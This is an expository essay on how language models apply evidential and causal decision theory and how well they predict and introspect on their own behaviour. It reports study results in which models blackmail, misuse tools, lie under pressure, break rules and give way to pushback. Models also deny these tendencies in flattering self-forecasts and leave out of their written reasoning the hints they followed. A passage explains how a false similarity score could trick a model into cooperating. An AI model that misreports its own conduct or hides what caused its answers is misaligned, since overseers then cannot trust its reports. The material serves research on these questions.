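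A language model can easily mistake its own words for evidence, because it receives them and the user's words as one sequence of text. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts the customer's correction that it has tacos, and says cheeseburgers again when the customer next asks. The assistant has treated its own earlier statements as evidence about the menu. Ortega and colleagues argue that a model should treat the user's words as observations and its own as interventions. The distinction makes little difference if the user's words already settle what the user means or knows.

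They also describe a way to train for it. The model chooses an act, and then an expert who can see the hidden information reveals what they would have done at that point. Training penalises the model for giving the expert's act a low probability, whatever the model did. The expert has to be available during training, because a recording in which the expert opened box 1 can't show what the expert would have done after the model opened box 2. Another recording that starts with box 2 doesn't help, because the prize may have been somewhere else. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't solve this, and in 2021 Ortega and colleagues considered it an open problem.

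Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model acts, receives a reward, and learns from the results of its own acts instead of an expert's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 mentions an argument that reinforcement learning could push models towards CDT, because many training methods favour acts that cause a high reward.

Learning from records and learning from rewards may lead a model to different choices in a prisoner's dilemma with a copy. Suppose many samples from one model play each other in pairs. Each scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 3 and the other scores 0. Whatever the others do, a sample scores 1 more by defecting. Training that strengthens whatever scored above average will therefore strengthen defection, even though every sample would score higher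 if all cooperated than if all defected.

### When one's own acts really are evidence

Treating every past act as an intervention can also be a mistake. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) consider an agent that is part of its environment and can't observe some facts about itself. In one example, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and has unpleasant side effects. The agent can pet a kitten, which is enjoyable and doesn't cause infection. As in the smoking problem, an EDT agent abstains, while a CDT agent pets it.

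The two agents treat their *past* acts alike. If either has petted every kitten it met last week, it concludes that it is probably infected. They differ only over acts they have yet to perform. (Everitt and colleagues show that EDT can be extended to a series of choices in two ways, since the agent can condition on its next act alone or on its whole plan.)

This seems to contradict the rule that a model can learn only from the effects of its acts, but the two cases differ in what the hidden fact influences. The location of the prize affected the expert's choices but not the model's, whereas the parasite affects the agent's own choices. An infected agent that ignored its history with kittens would lose good evidence. A designer therefore has to know whether a hidden cause acts on the system itself or only on the people it learned from, and recordings of those people can't show which.

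### Using an intention before acting on it

Bareinboim and colleagues describe a case in which an agent can profit from evidence about itself. A casino has two slot machines. Gamblers don't realise that their preference between the machines depends on whether they are drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. The casino knows this, and its machines can detect drunkenness, so it sets the payouts based on both factors. The four combinations of drunk or sober and blinking or not blinking are equally common.

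| Situation | Machine the gambler goes for | Chance of winning there | Chance on the other machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| sober, not blinking | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| sober, blinking | 2 | 10% | 50% |
| drunk, not blinking | 2 | 20% | 40% |
| drunk, blinking | 1 | 20% | 40% |

The law requires machines to pay out at least 30% of the time. When inspectors test this by assigning gamblers to machines at random, both machines pay out exactly 30% of the time. Gamblers who choose their own machine win only 15% of the time on either one. Neither rate is a reason to prefer one machine, and standard learning algorithms did no better than choosing at random.

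A gambler who is about to play machine 1 is either sober in front of steady lights or drunk in front of blinking ones. Playing it gives an average 15% chance of winning, while switching to machine 2 gives 45%. A gambler about to play machine 2 has the same odds for staying and switching. The best policy is to notice which machine you are about to play and then play the other one.

Watching the casino floor wouldn't reveal this, because nobody who intends to play machine 1 ends up on machine 2. There are no cases from which to estimate the chance of winning after such a switch. With two machines, one can calculate this chance by combining the observations with the inspectors' results. Half of the people the inspectors sent to machine 1 would have chosen it anyway, and they win 15% of the time. Since the whole group wins 30% of the time, the other half must win 45% of the time. With more machines,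 Bareinboim and colleagues suggest stopping players just before they act, recording which machine they intended to play, and assigning machines at random among players with the same intention.

The intention works much like a tickle. The gambler notices it before acting, and it is evidence about the hidden state. Once the gambler has taken it into account, the final choice gives no further evidence about that state, as long as drink and lights affect the choice only through the intention.

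But the gambler's intention plays a different role in the decision from the smoker's craving. The smoker would smoke whether they discovered that they had the craving or that they didn't. The gambler's best act depends on what the intention reveals, and the right response is to override the intention. This works because the machines respond to the gambler's state and not to the final choice. A casino that could predict the switch could set its payouts against that too.

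The intention must also form the same way it did in the people who supplied the data. A gambler who has learned to switch may first lean towards the machine they plan to switch *from*, and their lean is then no evidence of whether they are drunk. The same could happen to a language model if its developers recorded a draft answer before letting it revise, because knowing it can revise might change the draft.

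### What language models say

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some test capability by asking what a given theory recommends, and others test attitude by asking what the model favours when EDT and CDT disagree. Models that did better on the capability questions tended to favour EDT's answers.

In June 2026, Anthropic found the same pattern in its recent models. Both scores also rose when the models used more computation for reasoning. But Mythos 5's written reasoning suggests that it may favour something other than EDT. In 102 transcripts, the model worked out what functional decision theory (FDT) or one of its relatives would recommend. In 90 of these, it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose their shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it rejected EDT's answer in 10.

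Those 12 cases matter most for safety, because the questions on which EDT and functional decision theory agree include disputed ones such as Newcomb's problem. One of the 12 was the researcher's letter about a scandal. Mythos 5 worked out that an EDT agent would pay $100 million, described this as "managing the news", and refused to pay. It also recognised the problem from *Functional Decision Theory*, recalled which answer that paper defends, and inferred that this was the expected answer, so its refusal may show only that it knew the published answer.

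The attitude score has other weaknesses. Emery Cooper, who co-wrote the dataset, went through the answers of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, and set aside a group of questions that don't measure attitude cleanly. In one example, described in the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an AI assistant notices that a program will train an agent to behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as a CDT answer, although someone who favoured EDT might easily say the same.

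Cooper also noticed that Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking in a variant of the smoking problem where EDT, given the tickle defence, would smoke. Cooper lists this as a CDT answer, although it looks like news management and CDT recommends smoking in the ordinary smoking problem. The variant is presumably closer to Treutlein's robots, where a CDT agent abstains because it ignores what its own choice would reveal.

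An informal test from early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, asked seven models for their "personal answers". All seven said they would take one box in Newcomb's problem. The six that also answered the smoking problem all said they would smoke, though Kimi K2.5 was not very confident. These answers fit functional decision theory, but they also fit EDT as defended by Ahmed, who accepts the tickle defence only for smoking-type cases. The models may also have simply learned the most popular answers.

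The test then reduced the million dollars to $1,001, and DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. The post treats switching as a sign that a model isn't reasoning from principle, but an EDT agent might well switch too. If the predictor is 99% accurate, an EDT agent expects $991 from taking one box (0.99 × $1,001) and $1,010 from taking both ($1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001). It would do better with one box only if the accuracy were above 99.95%. Grok 4 did much the same calculation as DeepSeek and still took one box, which neither EDT nor CDT recommends at 99% accuracy.

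### What language models choose

A model that describes one-boxing as rational may not act on that view when it has to make a decision. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-round prisoner's dilemma, told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision 10 times. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

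| Model | Choices as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | always defect at 0%, and always cooperate once the score passes a point between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | cooperates 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but falls back to 0% above that |
| GPT 5.4 mini | defects at every score |
| GPT-4o | mixes both acts at every score |

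The models' written reasoning indicates that the six in the top row weren't cooperating out of kindness, since it mostly concerned the model's own payoff and rarely the total for both players. As the score rose, the models argued more often that similar players would reach the same conclusion. Some treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice as them and calculated expected values from it, which is the evidential formula. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it couldn't affect, even at a score of 100%.

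The evidential formula needs an assumption about what a player who doesn't match will do. Most often the models assumed that such a player would defect, but a few assumed it would do the opposite of what the model did. With the payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0 used above, cooperating at a score of 60% is worth 1.2 on either assumption. Defecting is worth 1 if a player who doesn't match always defects, and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 if it does the opposite. Two models that both reason evidentially can therefore choose differently at the same score.

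Many people think it is wise to cooperate with a player who really does reason similarly, though this is disputed. But Kundu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted even to similarity scores that were random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when they learned that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. When models judged similarity by reading another model's reasoning, they consistently rated it as very similar to their own.

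An opponent that always defects could exploit this by presenting a false score of 90%. A model that believed the score would take its own cooperation as evidence that the opponent would cooperate too, and would expect 1.8 from cooperating. Because the opponent defects whatever the model does, the model would get 0, when defecting would have earned it 1.

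## How well language models predict their own behaviour

The tickle defence fails against a developer who has tested a model many times, unless the model also knows what the developer learned from those tests. Self-prediction tests measure this knowledge by comparing a model's forecast of its own behaviour with what it does.

Many of these tests also check for *privileged access*, which is information a system has about itself that an outside observer with the same behavioural record lacks. The tickle defence doesn't require it, because a model could learn its habits from the record. But a model without privileged access has no advantage over a predictor who holds the same record.

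### Predicting a single answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict their own responses to hypothetical prompts. In one task, they quoted the start of a Wikipedia sentence and asked what the second character of the model's continuation would be. In another, they described a business decision and asked whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking option. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They then gave it the original prompt separately and compared its response with its prediction.

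Before any extra training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on 30,000 questions about their own behaviour with the correct answers. On new kinds of prompt, GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. To test for privileged access, they trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour and compared how well the two predicted that behaviour.

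| Model to be predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy of the other model, trained on the same record |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in forecasting Llama's behaviour levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had been trained to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these answers were about self-prediction. Where the model's behaviour had changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old 21.7%.

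Binder and colleagues took these results as evidence of privileged access. They suggested that a model might simulate its answer internally and then read off the property it was asked about. A long text is hard to simulate in one step, which would explain why the trained models could not predict the length of their responses, the tone of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. The training also did not clearly help models coordinate with copies of themselves.

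The models' advantage in predicting themselves disappeared when they had to predict whether they would change an answer under pressure from the user. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's record, did so 76.5% of the time. A predictor in a Newcomb-like problem would study behaviour much more like giving way to pressure than like choosing the second character of a sentence.

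### Is it privileged access?

A model could also predict itself better than another model does just because the two models differ. To control for this, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared models with nearly identical ones. Their 21 open models included some that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. They measured which of two sentences a model gave the higher probability, then asked it which was better English. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model.

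Song and colleagues found no such advantage, either for grammar or for choosing the next word, once they controlled for how similar the models were. They did not train the models to predict themselves, so their result doesn't refute Binder and colleagues' finding, but it does offer another explanation for it. They also acknowledged that larger, closed models might do better.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue for a stricter definition of introspection, under which a system must learn about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. Someone who reads their own temperature off a thermometer isn't introspecting, because anyone else could read it too. The researchers asked models to write a sentence and then judge whether their sampling temperature, which controls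 how random their output is, was high or low. Models told to write a "crazy" sentence nearly always answered "high", whatever the real setting. Models were no better at judging their own temperature than other models were at judging it.

The 2026 results conflict. In the tasks that *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) studied, a simple statistical model given only a numerical encoding of the question did as well as the language model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the cross-training test with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found no advantage for the model predicting itself. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a Qwen model sometimes predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself, although another pair of models had an advantage in predicting themselves on one task.

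*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations did, even when those models were stronger. Some of this advantage may come from the model's access to its own written reasoning, but it also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which do not write out their reasoning before answering.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the earlier experiments as showing that a model predicts its own behaviour better than other models do, because it has access to the concepts it has learned. The paper adds that this does not require the model to be aware of its own processing. Screening off depends only on the accuracy of the forecast, so a model without such awareness could still be protected.

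### Forecasting one's own conclusion

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models without training them for the task. In one test, a model had to name a particular word of the answer it was about to give. Most models named the correct word between 38% and 60% of the time.

Another test comes closer to the deliberating agents of decision theory. Naphade and colleagues generated 750 ethical dilemmas, each with two options, and kept the 196 on which three AI judges disagreed most. For each dilemma, a model gave its immediate probabilities for the two options and separately forecast the probabilities it would give after reasoning step by step. The researchers then had it reason through the dilemma several times and averaged the resulting probabilities. GPT-5.2's forecasts were much closer to these averages than its immediate probabilities were.

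This may be partly because the forecasts were more cautious. Naphade and colleagues used KL divergence, which heavily penalises misplaced confidence; lower scores are better. Suppose a model ends up giving option A a probability of 60%. An immediate answer of 99% scores about 1.17, while a forecast of 50% scores about 0.02. A model that couldn't predict its conclusions at all could therefore beat its immediate answers by always forecasting an even split.

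Across all the tasks, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). But this comparison did not control for how similar the models were, so the objection from near-twins applies here too.

The forecasts and the reasoning also took place in separate runs, so the test doesn't cover cases like the scandal letter, in which an agent's forecast of its own choice can change that choice.

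### Predicting tendencies across situations

A model that can predict its next answer may still not know its dispositions, because a disposition covers many situations. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is the most thorough test of whether models know their dispositions. It uses nine evaluations, covering factual knowledge, demographic bias, giving way to a user's objections, choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points, lying under pressure, misusing tools, breaking an airline's rules, transferring customers to a human, and extreme misconduct such as blackmail.

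Each evaluation measures the model's behaviour under several conditions. In the evaluation of giving way to objections, each condition is an exam subject, and the model's rate is how often it abandons a correct answer in that subject when the user disagrees. The model forecasts its rate for each condition, and its score is the correlation between the forecasts and the measured rates. A score of 1 means the forecasts and measured rates rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means the forecasts don't help to tell high-rate conditions from low-rate ones.

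Blandfort and Pawar compared 15 prediction methods on 12 model entries. Six were small or mid-sized models. The other six were three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each with reasoning on and off.

Even a perfect forecaster would score below 1, because the measured rates contain chance error. If a model's true rate in a subject is 30% and the researchers test it on 20 questions, the measured rate will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. If the true rates also differ by about 10 points from subject to subject, half the variation in the measured rates is noise, and someone who knew every true rate would score only about 0.7. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this maximum score, the *noise ceiling*, for each model on each evaluation and left out pairs where it was below about 0.71.

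The study excluded 15 of the 108 combinations. In nine of these, the model never showed the behaviour, so there were no differences between conditions to predict. The study therefore provides the least evidence about the best-behaved models. GPT-5.5, for example, never took the harmful action in the blackmail evaluation or the others like it.

### Taking the self out of the question

Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's forecasts about itself with forecasts that needed no self-knowledge. The table gives average correlations for models with different amounts of information.

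| Information given | Model asked about itself | Model asked about capable AI agents in general | Another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (other models' answers about themselves) |
| the model's own record in other conditions | 0.19 | not tested | 0.28 (an outside model reading the same record) |
| the exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (other models' answers about themselves) |

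More information improved the predictions, but even with the exact questions, the typical score was only 27% of the noise ceiling. Asking a model about itself worked about as well as asking it about AI agents in general, since the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance. Averaging how the other models behaved, without asking any model anything, gave a correlation of 0.53.

Comparison with the 0.35 puts the individual model at a slight disadvantage, because averaging several models' answers cancels out some of their errors. In a fairer comparison, Blandfort and Pawar scored each model's answers against every model's behaviour. With the exact questions, the answers correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with that of other models, a self-advantage of 0.02.

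One possible explanation is that all the models behave alike, which would leave little self-specific knowledge to find. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar calculated

self-specific share = 1 - (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between a model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling. The share was about 0.04 for factual knowledge, because models find the same subjects hard, and about 0.10 for choosing wrong answers for points. It reached about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules. So there was plenty to know about individual models in some evaluations.

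Models may still have a little self-specific knowledge. After Blandfort and Pawar removed what the other models' behaviour could predict, forecasts based on the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with a model's own behaviour. Most of this correlation came from two behaviours, demographic bias and giving way to objections. It could reflect self-knowledge or skill at reading the questions.

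Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, reached a similar result by a different method. Contreras wrote a 300-item questionnaire about behaviour typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests, and had 151 people rate samples of the models' behaviour. The models' answers had an average correlation of 0.09 with the ratings. Models were better at reporting how wordy they were, with a correlation of 0.40.

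### Flattering answers

Asking a model about itself does change its answers. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that had only a description forecast rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. With the exact questions, the difference was 0.09. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, models rated themselves slightly higher than AI agents in general. (Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results.)

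A model's more flattering prediction is sometimes the more accurate one. When predicting how often they would choose wrong answers to earn points, models were about right on average about themselves but overestimated the rate for AI agents in general by 31 percentage points. In the tool-misuse evaluation, however, every model predicted that it would never misuse a tool, and these forecasts were 42 percentage points too low on average.

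Explaining a behaviour more clearly could make a model deny it more strongly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast for choosing wrong answers to gain points was 75%, but it fell to zero when the question spelled out the behaviour.

Blandfort and Pawar observed that models asked "would you" tend to state a policy, such as "I would not", while models asked about AI assistants estimate how often assistants do something. The first kind of answer is more like an intention than a disposition, and the intention may be sincere even if the model gives way 40% of the time.

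If every model gives the same denial, the denial does not distinguish models that misbehave from models that don't. An EDT agent that understood this would give its own denial no weight, so its act would be as much evidence as it would be without the denial. But an agent certain of its denial would be safe in the narrow sense even if the denial was false.

### Frontier models and long tasks

Blandfort and Pawar compared frontier models with smaller ones on four short-answer evaluations. When the models saw only a description, the frontier models' forecasts of their own behaviour scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models'. The 95% confidence interval runs from -0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. When the models saw the exact questions, the frontier models' forecasts scored 0.36 and the smaller models' scored 0.32.

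Reasoning improved the forecasts of two of the three frontier models when they saw the exact questions. Their forecasts about AI agents in general also improved, which suggests that reasoning helped them understand the questions rather than know themselves better. The frontier models' forecasts also matched smaller models' behaviour about as well as they matched the frontier models' own.

The evidence is weaker for agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools or deals with a simulated customer over many steps. The model usually saw only the start of the task, so its forecasts may have been poor just because long interactions are hard to predict. The airline evaluations also had only seven test conditions each. Limited information doesn't explain the poor forecasts in the blackmail evaluation, where models saw the full scenario, including all the e-mails, and still nearly always forecast a rate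 of zero.

In that evaluation, observing a model predicted its behaviour better than asking it to forecast that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write new scenarios from a short description and counted how often the tested model misbehaved in them. The counts had a correlation of 0.56 with its behaviour in the real evaluation, compared with 0.18 for its own forecasts. Across all nine evaluations, however, the average correlation for this method was only 0.14.

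### Training that changes what the model predicts

If models don't know their dispositions, developers might train them on records of their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models. Each model had to predict how much more readily it agrees that it has some trait when agreeing means saying "yes" than when it means saying "no", a quirk that varies a lot between models. The researchers trained each model on its measured rates, then measured its behaviour again and compared its forecasts with both sets of measurements.

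| Model | Forecasts and behaviour before training | New forecasts and new behaviour | New forecasts and old behaviour | Average change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | -0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

(The first three columns of figures are correlations.)

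All four models predicted their own behaviour better after training, but the training also changed that behaviour. Qwen's forecasts fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, because retraining a model on its new behaviour may change that behaviour again. They say Llama's forecasts also partly describe its old behaviour, although in their figures the forecasts fit its new behaviour better.

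Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, give some reason for optimism. They trained models to explain which parts of a prompt had influenced their answers, using explanations that were correct for earlier versions of the same models. After training, the models' explanations often described their current behaviour more faithfully than that of the earlier versions. This held as long as the old explanations stayed sufficiently correlated with the current behaviour, so a large enough change in behaviour could presumably eliminate the effect.

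Blandfort and Pawar also found that the benefits of training on behavioural records were narrow. They compared models on four of the nine evaluations before and after training and found no consistent improvement. Some apparent gains arose because training made a model behave more like other models, so its behaviour was easier to predict without self-knowledge.

Blandfort and Pawar then repeated the kind of training that Binder and colleagues had used. Llama's accuracy at predicting properties of a single answer rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its forecasts and its actual rates across situations barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that a model already computes much of its answer when it processes a prompt, so training only has to teach it to report this, whereas it doesn't compute its rate across a thousand prompts when it processes one of them. This conjecture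 would explain how models can predict single answers fairly well and still predict their dispositions poorly.

### From correlation to screening off

In the smoking example, an EDT agent needed a report that was right 98.2% of the time when the harm was ten times the benefit. A correlation of 0.24 is not directly comparable with that figure. It measures how well a model can tell the situations where it does something often from those where it does it rarely, but an agent facing a single choice needs to know its disposition in that situation.

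A model can do well on one of these and badly on the other. Suppose a model takes one box 97% of the time under every wording of Newcomb's problem and always forecasts 97%. It would score zero because its forecasts never vary, even though they match what a developer would find by testing it. Another model might give way to objections at rates of 40%, 50% and 60% in three subjects and forecast 0%, 1% and 2%. It would score 1, even though its forecasts are 40 to 58 percentage points too low.

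For a rough sense of scale, suppose that half of all models have a disposition and the other half lack it, and that reports are wrong equally often in both directions. If the correlation between report and disposition is r, a report is then right with probability (1 + r)/2. The last column applies this accuracy to the smoking example.

| Correlation | Accuracy of the report | Residual evidence in the smoking example |
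|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 0.24 | 62% | 0.55 |
| 0.53 | 76.5% | 0.49 |
| 0.96 | 98.2% | 0.10 |

A report as weak as the forecasts in *Strangers to Themselves* would therefore leave nearly all the residual evidence in place. Llama predicted whether it would give way to pressure with 74.5% accuracy, but only after special training. This result is easier to compare with what the agent needs, because the question had only two answers. It would fall just short of the accuracy needed when the harm is only twice the benefit.

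These experiments measure only the predictions models report, though, and a model might use information about itself that it can't report. One of Blandfort and Pawar's side experiments hints at this. Models read exam questions and predicted how another, named model would do on them. The forecasts correlated more closely with the forecasting model's own results (0.28) than with the named model's (0.21). Reading a question seems to trigger a model's own response, which then affects its forecast for any model. But the related self-advantage on exam questions nearly vanished in the final test, so this evidence is weak.

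### General and self-specific knowledge

Whether general knowledge of AI systems is enough depends on where the spurious correlation comes from. Suppose someone sets up Newcomb's problem for a model they have never tested, and puts the million in the opaque box if most AI systems take one box. The model's choice is then evidence about the contents only because the model resembles other AI systems. If the model already knows what most of them do, its own choice is no further evidence about the box, so an EDT agent takes both boxes without needing to know anything about its own peculiarities.

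If the person fills the box according to tests of this particular model, knowing that 60% of AI systems take one box doesn't tell the model whether it is one of them. Its choice is still evidence about its own disposition, and so about what is in the box. To remove that evidence, the model needs to know how it differs from other models, and Blandfort and Pawar found little knowledge of this kind.

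Even the models' general knowledge of AI agents was limited. Their forecasts reached only 0.28 with the exact questions, while the measured behaviour of other models reached 0.53. A model that could look up other models' test results would therefore usually know more about AI systems than one relying on its own impression.

A model could also get this self-specific knowledge by looking up its own results, as long as they covered its current situation and its developers had not retrained it since. When the record covered only other conditions, models used it poorly, scoring 0.19, compared with 0.28 for an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, that read the same record. An outsider with the record may therefore predict a model's tendencies better than the model can, and Huttegger's answer to the critics of the tickle defence does not cover an agent in that position.

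Someone trying to exploit an EDT agent would have good reason to choose a situation in which it behaves differently from other models. The airline evaluation is the clearest example among the nine, because other models' behaviour did not predict when a given model would break the rules. When models were shown the exact opening of each task, their forecasts about themselves had a correlation of 0.11 with what they did, and their forecasts about AI agents in general had a correlation of -0.09.

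## How well language models know their preferences and the causes of their choices

A model could forecast its own choices well and still lack what the tickle defence requires. Suppose the smoker in the original example has a forecast of its act that is right 99% of the time but contains no information about the desire beyond what the act would reveal. If the smoker imagines smoking, it puts its chance of having the desire at 0.9. If it imagines abstaining, it concludes that the forecast was wrong and puts the chance at 0.1. The residual evidence is still 0.56, the same as without a forecast. To remove it, the smoker has to know about the desire, because the desire drives the choice.

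Eells's argument also requires that only the agent's beliefs and desires connect the hidden state with the act. Experiments on language models are relevant to both requirements.

### Preferences that researchers chose at random

A model that claims to like high ceilings may only be repeating what most people like. To rule this out, *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) gave models random preferences. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 characters, each of whom always made the same kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between pairs of condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. His weight for each attribute was a random number between -100 and 100, so he was as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones. The models saw 50 choices by each character but never the weights.

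The researchers then gave the models new choices and inferred the weights the models were using. These closely matched the intended weights, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. The researchers used separate conversations to ask the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute, so that the models could not infer the answer from choices they had just made. As a control, they asked the original models, which had never learned these preferences, the same questions.

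| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| original model (control) | 0.10 | -0.01 |
| after learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| after practice at reporting weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| new characters, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| new characters, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

For the third row, the models practised on the correct weights for half of the characters and then reported the weights for the other half. The last two rows concern characters whose choices the models had never seen, so they had to decide, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. These rows are harder to interpret because a model could use the same common sense to guess Valjean's tastes and to describe them.

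This is some of the best evidence that a language model can know what it wants, at least when it is playing a role. To compare this with the accuracy the tickle defence needs, suppose that the actual and reported weights follow a joint bell curve. The model then reports the direction of a preference correctly about 68% of the time at a correlation of 0.54, and about 77% at 0.75. In the smoking example, 77% is just enough when the harm is twice the benefit, but a harm ten times the benefit requires 98.2%. The errors would mostly concern weak preferences, though, since a strong liking is harder to mistake for a dislike. People don't do much better, as the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for human choices is about 0.80.

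In the earlier paper *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues tested broader tendencies. They fine-tuned models on examples of risky or cautious choices and then asked the models to describe themselves. The conversation gave no hint of the training. A model trained on risky choices between lotteries would describe its predisposition as "risk-seeking". Plunkett and colleagues report that the models described their new tendencies with significant accuracy.

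Neither experiment shows how the models know. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training a model to take risks may also train it to call itself a risk-taker, without the model examining the tendency. That would be good enough for an EDT agent as long as the self-description kept matching the tendency. But later training could make the model cautious and leave its self-description unchanged. The self-description would then come from a separate process with its own errors, and such a report has to be very accurate before it screens anything off.

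*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites a follow-up study in which a model learned risk-seeking only through a vector added to its internal activity. The model could still describe the tendency, which makes a closer connection more plausible.

### Stated and revealed preferences

Models also have preferences that nobody set out to give them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between pairs of tasks and then perform the one they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, nearly every model most preferred "leisure" questions, which the researchers built from what models write when they are free to write anything. All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. The average effect implies that a model would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86% of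 the time.

More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This supports an assumption behind the tickle defence, that the agent has a consistent set of desires to know. In several models, however, the choice also depended heavily on which option came first. Wang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but the effect is still part of the models' behaviour. The order of the options is neither a belief nor a desire, so its influence violates Ahmed's assumption of mental causation. The violation is fairly mild because the model can see the order and take it into account.

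Wang and colleagues did not ask the models to state their preferences, so their results don't show whether the models knew what they preferred. Other studies they cite suggest that models often don't. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) found a substantial gap between models' stated values and their actions. Huang and colleagues (2026) found that different models state almost identical values, far more alike than people's, and that their behaviour often departs from what they say. Such similar self-descriptions are as uninformative about an individual model as the shared denials in *Strangers to Themselves*.

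A model might do better by relying on what is known about AI systems in general. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, pairs of models typically ranked the types of question similarly, with a correlation of about 0.79, but the correlation was only 0.5 to 0.6 for work tasks from different industries. Knowing how it was trained would help less. Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences, such as a dislike of real-estate work, have no obvious source in training.

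### Knowing which rule one follows

An experiment by Laine and colleagues comes close to testing Horwich's worry that an agent may not know how its beliefs and desires produce its choice. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* describes how they gave models scenarios in which two decision rules applied equally well and asked which rule the model would use. (To illustrate, someone continuing the series 2, 4 might add two and get 6, or double and get 8.) All the models did only marginally better than chance, although several were fairly good at predicting their outputs.

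Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, and current models may do better. If the result still holds, it weakens the defence more in Newcomb's problem than in the smoking case. A smoker needs to know only about their desire to smoke, but a predictor in Newcomb's problem may rely on whether the agent reasons evidentially or causally, which is the kind of fact these models could not report.

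### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers test whether this reasoning includes what caused the answer by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether a model that follows the hint also mentions it. In a 2025 Anthropic study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often didn't mention the hints they followed, and for some kinds of hint the rate of mention was as low as 25%.

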